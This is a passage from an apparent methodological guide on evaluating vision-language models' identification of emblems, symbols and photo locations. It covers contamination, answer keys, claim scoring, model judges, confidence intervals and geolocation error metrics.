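The test should use photographs that nobody has published online. A model may have trained on a published picture with its caption, and a model with web search may find the page it came from. In either case, a correct answer shows only that the model can match a known picture. *WorldBench* (2026) takes its images from search engines, which gives it great variety but leaves it open to this problem. For a private test, the analyst or a colleague can take the photographs and should remove any coordinates the camera stored in the files.

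It is hard to say how much contamination raises scores. In Huang and colleagues' study, GPT-4V correctly answered 74.5% of 800 questions about COCO images and 38.3% of 1,200 questions about newly generated images. But the researchers generated the new images from descriptions of what makes models fail, so those images would have been harder even if GPT-4V had never seen a COCO image.

Before any model sees a photograph, someone records the correct answer, its source and who checked it. For a crest, the source might be the club's website or an official register. For a street, it might be the photographer's notes, which a second person checks against a map. Zhou, Song and colleagues also record acceptable variants of each answer, plausible wrong answers, and a grade from 1 to 5 for the harm an error could do. The variants matter for emblems because a club may have an official name, a nickname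 and a name in another script. If two good sources disagree, it is better to drop the photograph than to penalise a model for the disagreement.

The question must not give the answer away. For example, "Which Cape Town pub is this?" can't test whether a model can tell that a photo was taken in Cape Town. A simple check is to ask all the questions without the images. For the test in *Beyond Entity Recognition* (2026), average accuracy was about 5% without the images, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 57.1% with them. If a model does well without the images, the questions need rewriting.

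The set also needs subjects grouped by familiarity, from famous to obscure. Otherwise, a good overall score may come entirely from famous landmarks. An analyst could use the four page-view bands in *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, or the number of Wikidata statements, which *Beyond Questions* divides into three groups at 20 and 50. In a random sample, *Beyond Questions* found 62% of entities in the lowest group and only 5% in the highest, so it drew equal numbers from each group to get enough entities at both ends.

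Page views are easy to look up, but *Think Before You Link* found that popularity measures of this kind miss many rare entities on which models fail. The paper counts how many language editions of Wikipedia cover the subject. An analyst could record both numbers and put subjects with no Wikipedia article in a separate group, which will include many village crests.

Equal groups make the results easy to compare but distort the overall average. Suppose a model identifies 80% of the famous subjects, 50% of the middling ones and 20% of the obscure ones (invented figures). The plain average is 50%. If 10% of the analyst's real material is famous, 20% middling and 70% obscure, the expected accuracy is

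0.1 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The test set should include some photographs for which the only right answer is "this cannot be determined", such as a crest too worn to read or a plain wall with no clue to the town. Without them, the test cannot measure whether the model declines to answer when it should. These photographs should resemble the unidentifiable ones that turn up in the analyst's work, given how much the choice of questions affected the results above.

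### Fixing the prompt and repeating the runs

LLaVA's CHAIR score nearly doubled when the prompt's wording changed slightly, so every photograph and every model should get exactly the same prompt. It should be the prompt the analyst intends to use at work, including any permission to answer "I don't know". The record of the test should include the model's exact version, the date, the settings, the image size and whether web search was on. Developers replace their models often, and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

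The same model can also give different answers to the same photograph, as Kosmos-2 did when it identified Sam Altman as two different people. Running each item several times, perhaps five, shows how often this happens. If a model names the right club in three of five runs, the item scores 0.6. It also helps to count the photographs that get the same wrong answer all five times, because a person who checks by repeating the question would not catch those errors.

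Running a model several times on the same photographs does not make the test set larger. Five runs on each of 52 photographs give 260 answers about only 52 subjects, and a model that has never seen a crest will probably fail on it all five times.

### Scoring the shield photograph claim by claim

Next, the marker splits each answer into claims and marks each one true, false or uncheckable. The description of the green shield makes eight.

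| Claim | Layer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| There is a shield | What is visible | True |
| The shield is green | What is visible | True |
| It has a white bird on it | What is visible | True |
| There is a doorway below it | What is visible | True |
| There is a hill in the background | What is visible | True |
| The sign shows the club's name | What is visible | False |
| The shield is the crest of a famous football club | What the thing is | False |
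| The street is in a capital city | Where it is | False |

Five of the eight claims are right, which gives an accuracy of 62.5%. Zhou, Song and colleagues instead use the share of claims that the evidence contradicts or does not support, which here is 3/8, or 37.5%. The three wrong claims are the ones an analyst would need, yet either figure makes the description look moderately good.

The overall figure also depends on how the marker splits the description into claims and how many safe remarks the model includes. If the marker treats "a green shield with a white bird above a doorway" as one claim, the description has two true claims and three false ones, and its accuracy falls to 40%. If the model had added five safe remarks about the wall and the sky, accuracy would have risen to 10 out of 13, or 77%. The marker needs a written rule for splitting claims, fixed before reading any answers.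 *MAVIS* (2025), a test of whether models cite their sources correctly, used GPT-4.1 to split its reference answers and got an average of 4.3 facts per answer, a figure that would have been different under another rule.

Reporting a separate score for each layer avoids most of this trouble. The shield description scores 5 out of 6 on what is visible, 0 out of 1 on what the thing is, and 0 out of 1 on where it is. Extra remarks about the sky can raise only the first score. Over a whole test set, the identity score measures what the analyst wants to know, which is how often the model is right when it names an emblem's owner.

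Accuracy alone would also favour a model that never names anything. If the model had described the shield and said that its owner was unknown, all its claims would have been true, but the analyst would not have learned whose it was. Counting only right answers would instead reward guessing. So for identity and place, the marker should count right, wrong and missing answers separately.

"Uncheckable" is for claims that neither the picture nor the recorded sources can settle. The marker can call the reading of the half-legible sign false only because someone recorded the sign's actual text. Uncheckable claims shouldn't count as true, but leaving them out without saying so can also mislead. If 20 identity claims are true, 20 are false and 10 are uncheckable, accuracy is 50% among the checkable claims but could be anywhere from 40% to 60% across all 50.

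Claim marks do not show whether a wrong location is one kilometre away or a thousand, so the distance also needs to be measured. The model's reasons and its stated confidence each need a separate score.

### Human markers and model judges

Marking claims by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The easiest method is to measure how similar the model's text is to a description that a person wrote. *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on comic-book pages by converting both texts to vectors and comparing them on a scale where identical texts score 1. MiniCPM scored 0.78, but people who read its descriptions of 31 pages found errors about both the characters and the scenery on every page. InstructBLIP mostly repeated the prompt and still scored 0.72. A description of the green shield with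 the wrong club's name would be very similar to one with the right name.

A model judge is a language model that reads a response and scores it. In *HaloQuest* the judge is Gemini, which receives the question, the verified answers and the response, picks out the main point of each, and decides whether they agree. Its scores matched people's in 95.3% of cases, compared with 93.4% for a simpler prompt.

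That figure is less impressive than it looks because most of the models in the study were usually wrong. By human marking, one of them, mPLUG-Owl2, was right only 9.2% of the time. A judge that marked all its answers wrong without reading them would agree with people in 90.8% of cases. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that reads nothing, both kinds of agreement are 90.8% and kappa is zero.

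The judge's errors also varied by model. On the questions without enough context, people gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same score, 80.6%, but the judge gave them 79.1% and 68.7%. It gave the larger MiniGPT4 51.2%, while people gave it 36.4%. An analyst who compared models by the judge's scores alone could choose the wrong one. Across all questions, Gemini as judge scored Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly higher than people did, and the two GPT models lower. It overscored several unrelated models by more than it did Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the pattern may not reflect a bias toward its own family.

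Splitting answers into claims automatically seems to make scores agree less with human judgments. Zhou, Song and colleagues compared four automatic scores with people's judgments of the same answers. A single grade from 0 to 10 for each answer agreed best (κ = 0.55), and the two claim-level scores agreed least (0.34 and 0.29). The better claim-level score flagged about 90% of the answers that people considered hallucinated, but its other published figures imply that people had accepted more than half of the answers it flagged.

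This is evidence against automatic claim marking, but it bears less on claim marking by people. Zhou, Song and colleagues suggest that their annotators judged severity by overall impression, which would favour a score that also rates the answer as a whole. They also found that one of their whole-answer measures can penalise a model for writing at length, because a longer text gives the detector more to react to.

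A judge is probably safest with a narrow task, such as deciding whether the name in the answer matches a name on the verified list. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna does this marking on three recognition tests. The judge should always have the verified answer, because a judge that can't identify a crest either may accept the famous lookalike that the model named.

For a test of 50 or 100 photographs, people can mark all the identity and place claims themselves. Two people should mark each answer independently, without knowing which model wrote it, and then settle disagreements by checking the recorded source. If the test is too large for that, they can mark a sample from every model and every layer, and compare their marks with the judge's before relying on the judge for the rest.

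### What 52 photographs can establish

Suppose a model correctly names 10 of 52 emblems, or 19.2%. Another 52 emblems of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval is a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a proportion *p* from *n* photographs, it is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

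where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.192 and *n* = 52, *z*²/*n* is 0.074, so the calculation is

(0.192 + 0.037 ± 0.113) / 1.074 = 0.213 ± 0.106

The interval runs from about 11% to 32%, so the test is good evidence that the model gets most emblems of this kind wrong. But it can't show whether the model gets one in eight right or nearly one in three.

The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is inaccurate for small tests. If a model makes no errors on ten photographs, it gives an error rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 28%, so ten error-free answers are weak evidence that a model is reliable.

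Dividing a small test into groups by familiarity makes each result much less certain. If the 52 emblems form four groups of 13, and the model names 6 in the most familiar group and 1 in the least familiar, the confidence intervals are about 23% to 71% and 1% to 33%. They overlap, even though one score is six times the other. *WikiVQABench* (2026) warns that even its 344 questions, built from Wikipedia and Wikidata, may be too few for comparing categories. An analyst needs roughly 250 photographs to estimate a success rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, and that many for each group reported separately.

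The formula assumes that the photographs are independent. Ten pictures of the same street count as closer to one picture than ten, and five runs on one picture do not count as five pictures. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the answer key or for differences between the test photographs and those the analyst will see later. If all 52 emblems came from football clubs in one country, the range of 11% to 32% would apply only to that country's clubs, and the model's success rate on military badges could be well outside it.

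## How to test descriptions of symbols

A model that misdescribes a badge may have missed a mark on it, never learned whose badge it is, or learned only one of its meanings. Asking "What is this emblem?" doesn't show which of these happened, because any of them can lead to the same wrong name. It is better to ask separately what marks are there, which symbol it is, and what it means in this setting. Each question should go into a new conversation, so that a name the model has already given doesn't affect its later answers.

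### Does the model see the marks?

Many symbols differ from another symbol by one small mark. In the British Army, for example, a corporal wears two stripes on the sleeve and a sergeant wears three. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on images of such symbols in *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*. In what they call discrete symbols, each unit has its own meaning, so misreading one stroke or line can change the meaning of the whole.

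Their test has more than 13,000 questions in 38 tasks. It covers five domains: language (handwritten Chinese characters), culture (emojis), mathematics, physics and chemistry. Each domain has three levels. At the first, a model has to recognise single marks. At the second it has to combine them, and at the third it has to find and correct errors or work out a meaning that depends on convention. The researchers tested nine models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 100:

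| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Find malformed handwritten characters | Most models below 2 (F1) |
| Find real characters used in the wrong place | GPT-4o and the Qwen models about 5 (F1) |
| Correct the handwritten text exactly | Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and InternVL3-8B reached 10 or more |
| Read an English word from emojis | GPT-4o 55.8 (F1) |
| Read an English idiom from emojis | GPT-4o 35.2 (F1) |
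| Read a four-character Chinese idiom from emojis | GPT-4o 3.3 (accuracy) |
| Name the type of function in a graph | Qwen2.5 37.3 (accuracy) |

The malformed characters are the most relevant to emblems. Each had a missing or misplaced stroke that made it no longer a real Chinese character, and the model had to point this out. Models often replaced it with the nearest real character without reporting the error, which Li, Kuang and colleagues call forced normalization. Some models also marked correct but untidy characters as malformed. A test therefore needs both altered and unaltered emblems, because a model that reports an anomaly in every picture would find every altered emblem.

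The study did not test whether models do the same to emblems.

Many of the models scored at least as well on the second level as on the first. The researchers think that these models make up for poor recognition with what they know from text. For example, a model may misread a curve and still explain it sensibly by reciting the properties of logarithms. The levels have different tasks, so higher scores on the second could just mean that its questions were easier. But five bilingual people who answered a sample of 1,000 questions did best on recognition and worse as the tasks became more complex, which is evidence against that explanation. Models sometimes did worse on the more complex tasks too. On emojis, GPT-4o's scores fell from words to idioms to Chinese idioms, much as a person's might.

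Naming a symbol correctly doesn't show that the model read its marks correctly, so an analyst needs to ask about the marks separately. The best pictures for this are ones where an answer from memory would be wrong.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, made test pictures by changing one feature of something familiar. For instance, they added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo and asked models how many stripes there were. For the logo test, they altered the emblems of three car brands and two shoe brands and showed them on cars and shoes. For the flag test, they added or removed one star or stripe on 20 national flags. The other subjects were animals with an extra leg, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids.

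The questions were neutral ("Count the legs of this animal"), and people had checked all the generated pictures. The researchers first showed the five models 66 unaltered images. The models identified every subject and gave every count correctly. On the altered versions they did very badly:

| Model | Altered logos, correct count | Altered flags, correct count | Altered images of all kinds, correct yes or no |
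|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 10.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.7% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.1% | 2.5% | 26.1% |
| o3 | 7.6% | 5.0% | 26.2% |
| o4-mini | 9.3% | 14.6% | 29.6% |
| Mean | 6.1% | 9.3% | 25.1% |

The last column gives results for yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", asked about a picture of a five-legged animal. A coin toss would score 50%, so the models were not guessing at random. Across all the subjects, 75.7% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

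The study's headline figure, an average of 17.05% on altered images, if anything overstates the models' accuracy. It includes the optical illusions, which have yes-or-no answers and on which the models scored 50.9%, about what guessing would give. Without them the average is 11.4%. The study also has fewer distinct pictures than images, because the 120 flag images are 40 pictures at three sizes each, and size made little difference to the results.

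Several further results bear on how to set up a test:

- **Background:** When the researchers removed the background, average accuracy rose from 17.1% to 38.1%. An analyst should therefore test a close crop of the emblem as well as the whole photograph.
- **Names:** When they printed the subject's name on the altered image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. A caption or a colleague's label could do the same.
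- **Instructions:** It helped only slightly to tell the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image. Examples of altered subjects did not help.
- **Tools:** With tools for examining the image, o4-mini rose only from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used them on fewer than a third of the questions.

People also found the images hard, scoring between roughly 45% and 96% under time limits. But the vision encoder seems to have kept most of the necessary information, since a simple classifier using only the encoder's output got 95.3% of the leg counts right. This suggests that the language model overrides this information, at least for animals.

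Newer models may do much better. Vo, Dang and colleagues saw similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4, but the Chinese company ByteDance has since reported large gains, and says in *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* that its 2026 models lead the industry on this test. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*, the rivals compared include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The seven scores in ByteDance's results table range from 21.4 to 77.4.

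So the weakness is not permanent in VLMs. But these are a developer's own figures, and they combine results for flags and logos with those for chessboards. The test images have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. A model that has learned to count the stripes on an altered Adidas shoe may still miss an extra star on a regimental badge, so an analyst should test it with altered emblems from their own material.

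### Does it name the right symbol?

The leading models of 2025 could already name some of the world's best-known flags and logos in Vo, Dang and colleagues' unaltered images. There seems to be no good public benchmark that tests whether models can name coats of arms, military or organisational insignia, or religious and regional emblems, and that reports accuracy from the famous to the obscure. The study's 20 flags don't fill this gap, because the researchers chose subjects the models would know.

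There is more specialised research on rare scripts. Li, Kuang and colleagues mention work on Chinese oracle bones, Egyptian hieroglyphs and ancient Yi, a script from southwest China. This work is about reading ancient texts, but an analyst who finds unfamiliar lettering on a wall usually has to identify the script first. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

The nearest substitute is a general recognition test such as WorldVQA. The best WorldVQA result described earlier was Gemini 3 Pro's 47.4%, but ByteDance has since published a table for its Seed2.1 models with a top score of 53.0. The test covers far more than symbols. Its questions about brands come closest to emblems, but brand scores probably overstate how well a model will do on the emblems of a village council or an infantry company, which don't pay for publicity as businesses do for their logos.

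Larger models may get better at naming subjects but worse at seeing what is in the image. The biggest Qwen3-VL model named more of WorldVQA's subjects than a smaller one. But when Vo, Dang and colleagues compared model sizes within two open families, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger models tended to do worse on altered images and gave the familiar answer about 1.26 times as often. One explanation is that larger models have memorized more and rely on it more. These results come from different models and tests, so they only suggest a trade-off, but that possibility is worth checking and is a good reason to report the two scores separately.

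An analyst who needs to know how well a model describes unit patches or municipal arms will have to measure it. A useful test set contains emblems from one family, such as the football clubs of one region, because they share colours and animals and are easy to confuse. If the set includes the green shield with the white bird, it should also include every better-known green shield with a white bird.

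The answer key should list correct answers at several levels of detail. For the shield, these might be "a football club", "a club from this region" and the club's name. A model that stops at the region has given a correct and useful answer and should get credit at that level. A model that names the wrong club from the right region is still wrong about the club.

The key also needs dated old versions of each emblem, since clubs and armies redesign theirs. Different drawings of a coat of arms can be equally correct, because heraldry records arms in a formal description called a blazon, which artists may draw in different styles. "Vert, a dove argent" means a silver or white dove on a green shield, whatever the shade of green or the shape of the shield. A model shouldn't lose points for missing these differences in style.

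The key should also distinguish naming a symbol from naming the place where it appears. For example, it should mark "this is the club's crest" and "this is the club's building" separately, because the crest above a doorway may mean that the club owns the building, or that a supporter runs a bar there.

When a model names the wrong club, the analyst can ask it in a text-only conversation what the right club's crest looks like. If the model correctly describes a green shield with a white bird, it had learned the crest but did not recognise it in the photograph, and a closer crop might help. If it makes up a different crest, it probably never learned the real one, and a closer crop will not help. The analyst needs to check the answer against the register, because a model can also hallucinate a crest in text.

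A list of the wrong names is worth keeping because it can show whether a model repeats a few of them. Suppose a model misidentifies 40 crests and, for 26 of them, names one of the same three famous clubs (these figures are invented). The analyst would then know to be most suspicious when this model gives one of those three names.

### Does it give the meaning that holds in this setting?

Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI had outside experts look for its weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model correctly named the Templar Cross and explained its historical meaning, which goes back to a medieval military order. But it missed the symbol's modern meaning in the United States, where hate groups have adopted it.

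Every claim GPT-4V made about the cross may have been true, but a moderator relying on its answer could still have left up a hate group's banner. Scoring each claim for accuracy can't detect this kind of omission unless the answer key lists the meanings an answer must include.

The case is three years old and involves one symbol and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so it doesn't show how often a current model would make the same mistake. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4V recognised disinformation inconsistently, and suggested that this might depend on how well known and how recent the disinformation was. The same could be true of hate symbols, because a model will have less text to learn from about a new use of an old symbol than about a use that goes back centuries.

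Direct evidence on hate symbols in the VLMs of 2026 is scarce. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation classifiers, which flag unsafe images but do not describe them, on 39 images that showed hate symbols openly. The weakest flagged one image and the strongest flagged 33. These results don't measure how VLMs perform, but they show that a moderator can't assume an automatic filter will recognize these symbols. Even a high score doesn't prove that a classifier recognizes them, because one that flagged every image would have scored 39. A test therefore also needs harmless images of the same symbols, such as a swastika on a Hindu temple.

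The emoji tasks by Li, Kuang and colleagues provide some evidence on how models handle meanings that depend on convention. In one puzzle, a smiling face, a light bulb and a prohibition sign stood for "not the brightest bulb". The model recognised the face and the bulb but ignored the prohibition sign and answered "bright idea", nearly the opposite. A model that made the same error with a crossed-out swastika, which usually signals opposition to Nazism, would mistake opponents of Nazism for supporters.

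Chinese idioms were much harder. Some of the puzzles depended on sound, so that a picture of a bucket (*tǒng*) stood for a word meaning "same" (*tóng*). GPT-4o solved 3.3% of the four-character puzzles and 5.0% of the longer ones, although models did much better at recovering single characters. They could often identify the separate pictures without working out the idiom. Many towns and families have arms that make similar puns on their names, and a model that knows only the literal meaning of the animal on the shield will miss the pun. Still, a model that fails at emoji puzzles might know what a regional emblem stands for.

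### Why one mark can have several correct readings

Semiotics, the study of signs, distinguishes the form of a sign from the concept it stands for, and one form can stand for several concepts. The swastika is a sacred symbol for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, it was the emblem of the Nazi party, and a version of it marks Buddhist temples on Japanese maps. All of these meanings are correct, but usually only one applies to a particular photograph, and the model has to infer which from the place, the date and the other things in the picture.

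Symbols with more than one meaning need an exception to the general rule of dropping a photograph from the test set when two good sources disagree. The rule makes sense when two registers name different owners for the same crest, because at least one is wrong and the photograph is useless for testing. But when one source calls a cross a medieval emblem and another calls it a hate symbol, both may be right, and the photograph should stay in because the test is meant to cover such symbols.

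The answer key for a symbol can start with its documented meanings. For each meaning, it lists who uses the symbol that way, where and since when, with a source such as a heraldic register, a religious organisation or a monitoring group's list of hate symbols. The key then records which meanings each photograph supports and which details support them. Two people should decide this independently, and at least one should know the region. They should work only from the picture and any other information given to the model. If they know who took the photograph and the model isn't given that information, they may expect an answer that the picture can't justify.

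Here is how the key might look for three invented photographs of the Templar Cross:

| Photograph | The answer must say | The answer is wrong if it says |
|---|---|---|
| The cross on a tomb in a medieval church | It refers to the medieval order | It is a hate group's display |
| The cross on a jacket, next to the name of a known hate group | The group is using it as its own symbol | It has only its historical meaning |
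| The cross on a flag in a window, with no other clue | It has both uses, and the picture does not settle which applies | Either use is certain |

A model that gives the same answer for all three photographs gets one right without using the setting. It gets the tomb right if it always gives the historical meaning, the jacket if it always warns of hate groups, and the window if it always says the meaning is unclear. The three photographs should therefore count as one item, which a model passes only if it gets all three right, so giving the same answer every time scores zero.

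People who live with a symbol may disagree about its meaning. In the United States, for example, supporters of the Confederate battle flag have called it a sign of heritage, while opponents have called it a sign of racism. The answer key can require answers to attribute each view, so that its writers don't have to settle the dispute. An answer gets full marks if it reports what each side says, part marks if it leaves one side out, and no marks if it states one side's view as the only meaning.

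An answer that lists every meaning a symbol has ever had would satisfy most keys and help nobody. To catch this, the marker can count two things:

Coverage = required meanings the answer gives / all required meanings

Relevance = required meanings the answer gives / all meanings the answer gives

The key lists two required meanings for the flag in the window. A model that gives only the medieval one scores 50% for coverage and 100% for relevance. A model that gives ten meanings, including both required ones, scores 100% for coverage and 20% for relevance. A moderator worried about missing a threat may care more about coverage, while a journalist about to publish a caption may care more about relevance.

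Models sometimes decline to discuss hate symbols. GPT-4V did so in some cases but not in others, according to OpenAI. The marker should record refusals separately from "unknown" answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model recognised the symbol. If many answers are refusals, the model isn't suitable for that part of the work, however accurate its other answers are.

Meanings also change, so the answer key needs a date. A group may adopt a symbol that was harmless when someone wrote the key, and an answer that was complete then may now omit the most important meaning.

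### A compact protocol

A small test can combine these ideas by using three versions of each symbol. The original is the real emblem. The altered version differs from it in one countable feature. The invented version is an emblem in the same style that belongs to nobody.

| Version | Right answer about the marks | Right answer about the name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What the emblem shows | The owner |
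| Altered | The changed number or feature | "Unknown", or a resemblance to the owner's emblem with the difference stated |
| Invented | What the emblem shows | "Unknown" |

The safest way to make the altered versions is by hand in a drawing program. Vo, Dang and colleagues made their flags with code but used image generators for the logos, and when they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four. Whatever the method, someone has to check that the change is there and visible at the size the model will receive. They should also check that the change hasn't produced another real emblem, as removing a star from a flag easily can.

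An invented emblem can combine the colours, animals and shapes of real ones. Testers cannot prove that no club uses it, so they should record that they searched the relevant registers, ran an image search and found no owner.

The prompt should say that "unknown" is an acceptable answer. It is the correct answer for an invented emblem but counts as a missing answer for an original. The test should also cover what the originals mean, using at least two photographs of each in settings where its meaning differs.

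Results for the three versions should be reported separately. The models Vo, Dang and colleagues tested scored 100% on the original flags and 9.3% on the altered ones. With equal numbers of each, the combined accuracy would be about 55%, which hides an almost complete failure to notice the changes. If a model has to get both versions of a flag right to earn a point, its score can't exceed its accuracy on the altered flags.

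The invented emblems help estimate how often a name from this model is right. Suppose a test has 20 symbols in three versions (again with invented results). The model gives 14 right names, 4 wrong ones and 2 answers of "unknown" on the originals, and it names a real owner for 12 of the 20 invented emblems. Suppose the analyst then has 100 real photographs, half showing emblems like the originals and half showing emblems so obscure that the model treats them like invented ones. The first half will produce about 35 right names and 10 wrong ones, and the second half about 30 more wrong names. The analyst will therefore receive about 75 names, of which 35, or 47%, will be right.

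If the same model named an owner for only 2 of the 20 invented emblems, it would give 5 wrong names in the second half instead of 30. The analyst would receive 50 names, 70% of them correct, even though the model had not learned any new emblems.

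## How to test identifications of places

A wrong guess can be one street away or on another continent, so a test of geolocation has to measure how far off each guess is. The tester then has to summarize dozens or thousands of distances in one or two figures. Two of the several ways to do this can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### Four ways to sum up the misses

The model gives a pair of coordinates, and the tester compares them with the true ones, which usually come from the photographer's phone. Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023), in *PIGEON*, calculate the distance between the two points with the haversine formula, which treats the Earth as a sphere:

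*d* = 2*r* arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

Here *r* is the Earth's radius, φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the longitudes.

"PIGEON: Predicting Image Geolocations" uses the median distance error as its main summary. Half of the guesses are no further off than this distance, so a few absurd guesses hardly affect it. The PIGEON model, trained on Google Street View panoramas, had a median error of 44 km on 5,000 new locations. Its mean error was 252 km because a minority of guesses were very far off. An analyst who knows only the median can't tell how far off those guesses were.

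Researchers also count the share of guesses within a fixed distance of the true location. Haas and colleagues use 1 km (street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). The labels are approximate, since a point 10 km from the centre of Geneva can be in France. At the 1 km limit, a guess 1.1 km away and a guess on the wrong continent both count as misses.

The third measure comes from GeoGuessr, an online game that puts players in a Street View scene and asks them to mark the place on a map. The game's makers do not publish the scoring rule, but Haas and colleagues worked out an approximate formula for the world map from recorded results:

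score(*x*) = 5000 × *e*^(−*x*/1492.7)

where *x* is the error in kilometres.

Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, use this score together with a logarithmic one that runs from 0 to 100. They wrote the article for Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group. On their logarithmic scale, cutting an error from 5 km to 500 m earns as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. An invented scale of the same kind could give 100 points to a guess within 10 metres and 0 to one 10,000 km away:

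score(*x*) = 100 − (100/6) × log₁₀(*x*/0.01)

| Error | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | GeoGuessr score (out of 5,000) | Invented logarithmic score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 km | Yes | Yes | 4,998 | 72 |
| 5 km | No | Yes | 4,983 | 55 |
| 200 km | No | No | 4,373 | 28 |
| 2,000 km | No | No | 1,309 | 12 |

The GeoGuessr score barely changes when the error grows from 500 m to 5 km, although the investigator then has to search an area a hundred times as large. Even the false answer about the green shield would earn 4,868 out of 5,000 points if the street were in a village 40 km from the capital the model named.

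A logarithmic score has a different weakness, because a very close guess can make up for a hopeless one. On the invented scale, a model that is 10 metres off on one photograph and 2,000 km off on another averages 56 points, while a model that is 5 km off on both averages 55. GeoGuessr scoring ranks the second model far higher, with averages of about 3,155 and 4,983. Which model is better depends on the work. An investigator who will check every guess on a satellite map may prefer the first, while someone sorting thousands of pictures by region would want the second.

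GeoGuessr scores from different studies may not be comparable. *Geolocation with Real Human Gameplay Data* (2025) uses a scoring constant of 1,805 km for the world and 615 km for China. A 200 km miss earns 4,476 points with the world constant and 3,612 with the China constant.

Missing answers can distort an average even more. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 23 models explore Street View scenes and scored missing answers as zero. On one set of 80 locations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points, the score for an error of 2,076 km. But all of its zeros came from declining to answer. When it did answer (23 times, calculated from the averages), it averaged 4,324 points, equivalent to an error of about 217 km. Ranking models by the second average would also be unfair, because each model answers a different selection of questions. A tester should report both averages and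 the number of missing answers.

### Ten photographs from The Paper

A small test by the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) shows how much the choice of measure matters. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026) asks whether AI has overtaken people at geolocation. The outlet's fact-checkers collected ten photographs from colleagues' phones, each taken in a different country, and removed the stored coordinates. They gave six tools the same prompt, asking each tool once for the coordinates of each photograph.

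The free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-6, had a median error of 0.39 km. It placed six of the ten photographs within 1 km and seven within 25 km. The other three guesses were farther off, and the median would have been the same even if they had been on the wrong continent.

Gemini's median error across ten guesses was 259 km, but none of its individual errors was close to that. The median of ten errors is normally the average of the fifth- and sixth-smallest. Gemini placed five photographs within 25 km, so its sixth-smallest error must have been at least 493 km. If it had placed a sixth photograph within 25 km, its median error would have been 25 km or less.

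Ten photographs are too few to separate tools that differ by one or two answers. The 95% Wilson interval is 40% to 89% for seven successes out of ten, and 24% to 76% for five. The Paper warns that the results may be partly due to chance, because it used ten photographs and ran each tool only once.

ChatGPT and an open-source tool called Geo-Sleuth had the smallest median errors, but GeoSeer, a commercial geolocation service, got the highest total GeoGuessr score, followed by ByteDance's Doubao. GeoSeer and Doubao were slightly less precise on most photographs but more consistent across the ten. As a hypothetical example, a tool that is 0.4 km off on six photographs, 10 km off on one and 3,000 km off on three would have a median error of 0.4 km and score about 37,000 points out of 50,000. A tool that is 20 km off on all ten would score about 49,300, despite its much larger median error.

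Before the test, the fact-checkers rated each photograph's difficulty from 1 to 10. They gave a 1 to a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, which had a clear bus-stop sign and recognisable buildings. Gemini placed it in Japan, which is the main reason the photograph ranked only seventh by the tools' combined score. The photograph with the highest combined score was from Spain, and the fact-checkers had rated it 5. All six tools placed it within 1 km, and their combined score of 29,997 out of 30,000 implies an average error of about 140 metres.

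This is a problem for an analyst who plans to check only the pictures that look hard. The Los Angeles photograph looked like the safest of the ten, so someone who trusted the model on easy scenes would have accepted the wrong country.

### The larger tests

The Anthropic no-tools test that included the Cape Town pub was much larger, with 6,000 photographs from a public Flickr collection. The researchers sampled by continent, hid the stored coordinates and removed pictures that nobody could place, such as vector art and extreme close-ups.

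| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Sonnet 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had almost the same median error, but Kimi placed about 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km. Kimi also came close to Opus 5 on that measure, although Kimi's median error was more than twice as large. An analyst choosing between these models by median error alone would miss how often each one is accurate to within 1 km.

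With 6,000 photographs, the sampling error on the 1 km figures is only about one percentage point. The bigger uncertainty is how closely Flickr photographs resemble the ones an analyst receives. People post many pictures of sights and city centres on Flickr, whereas an analyst may get a frame from a video of an ordinary road.

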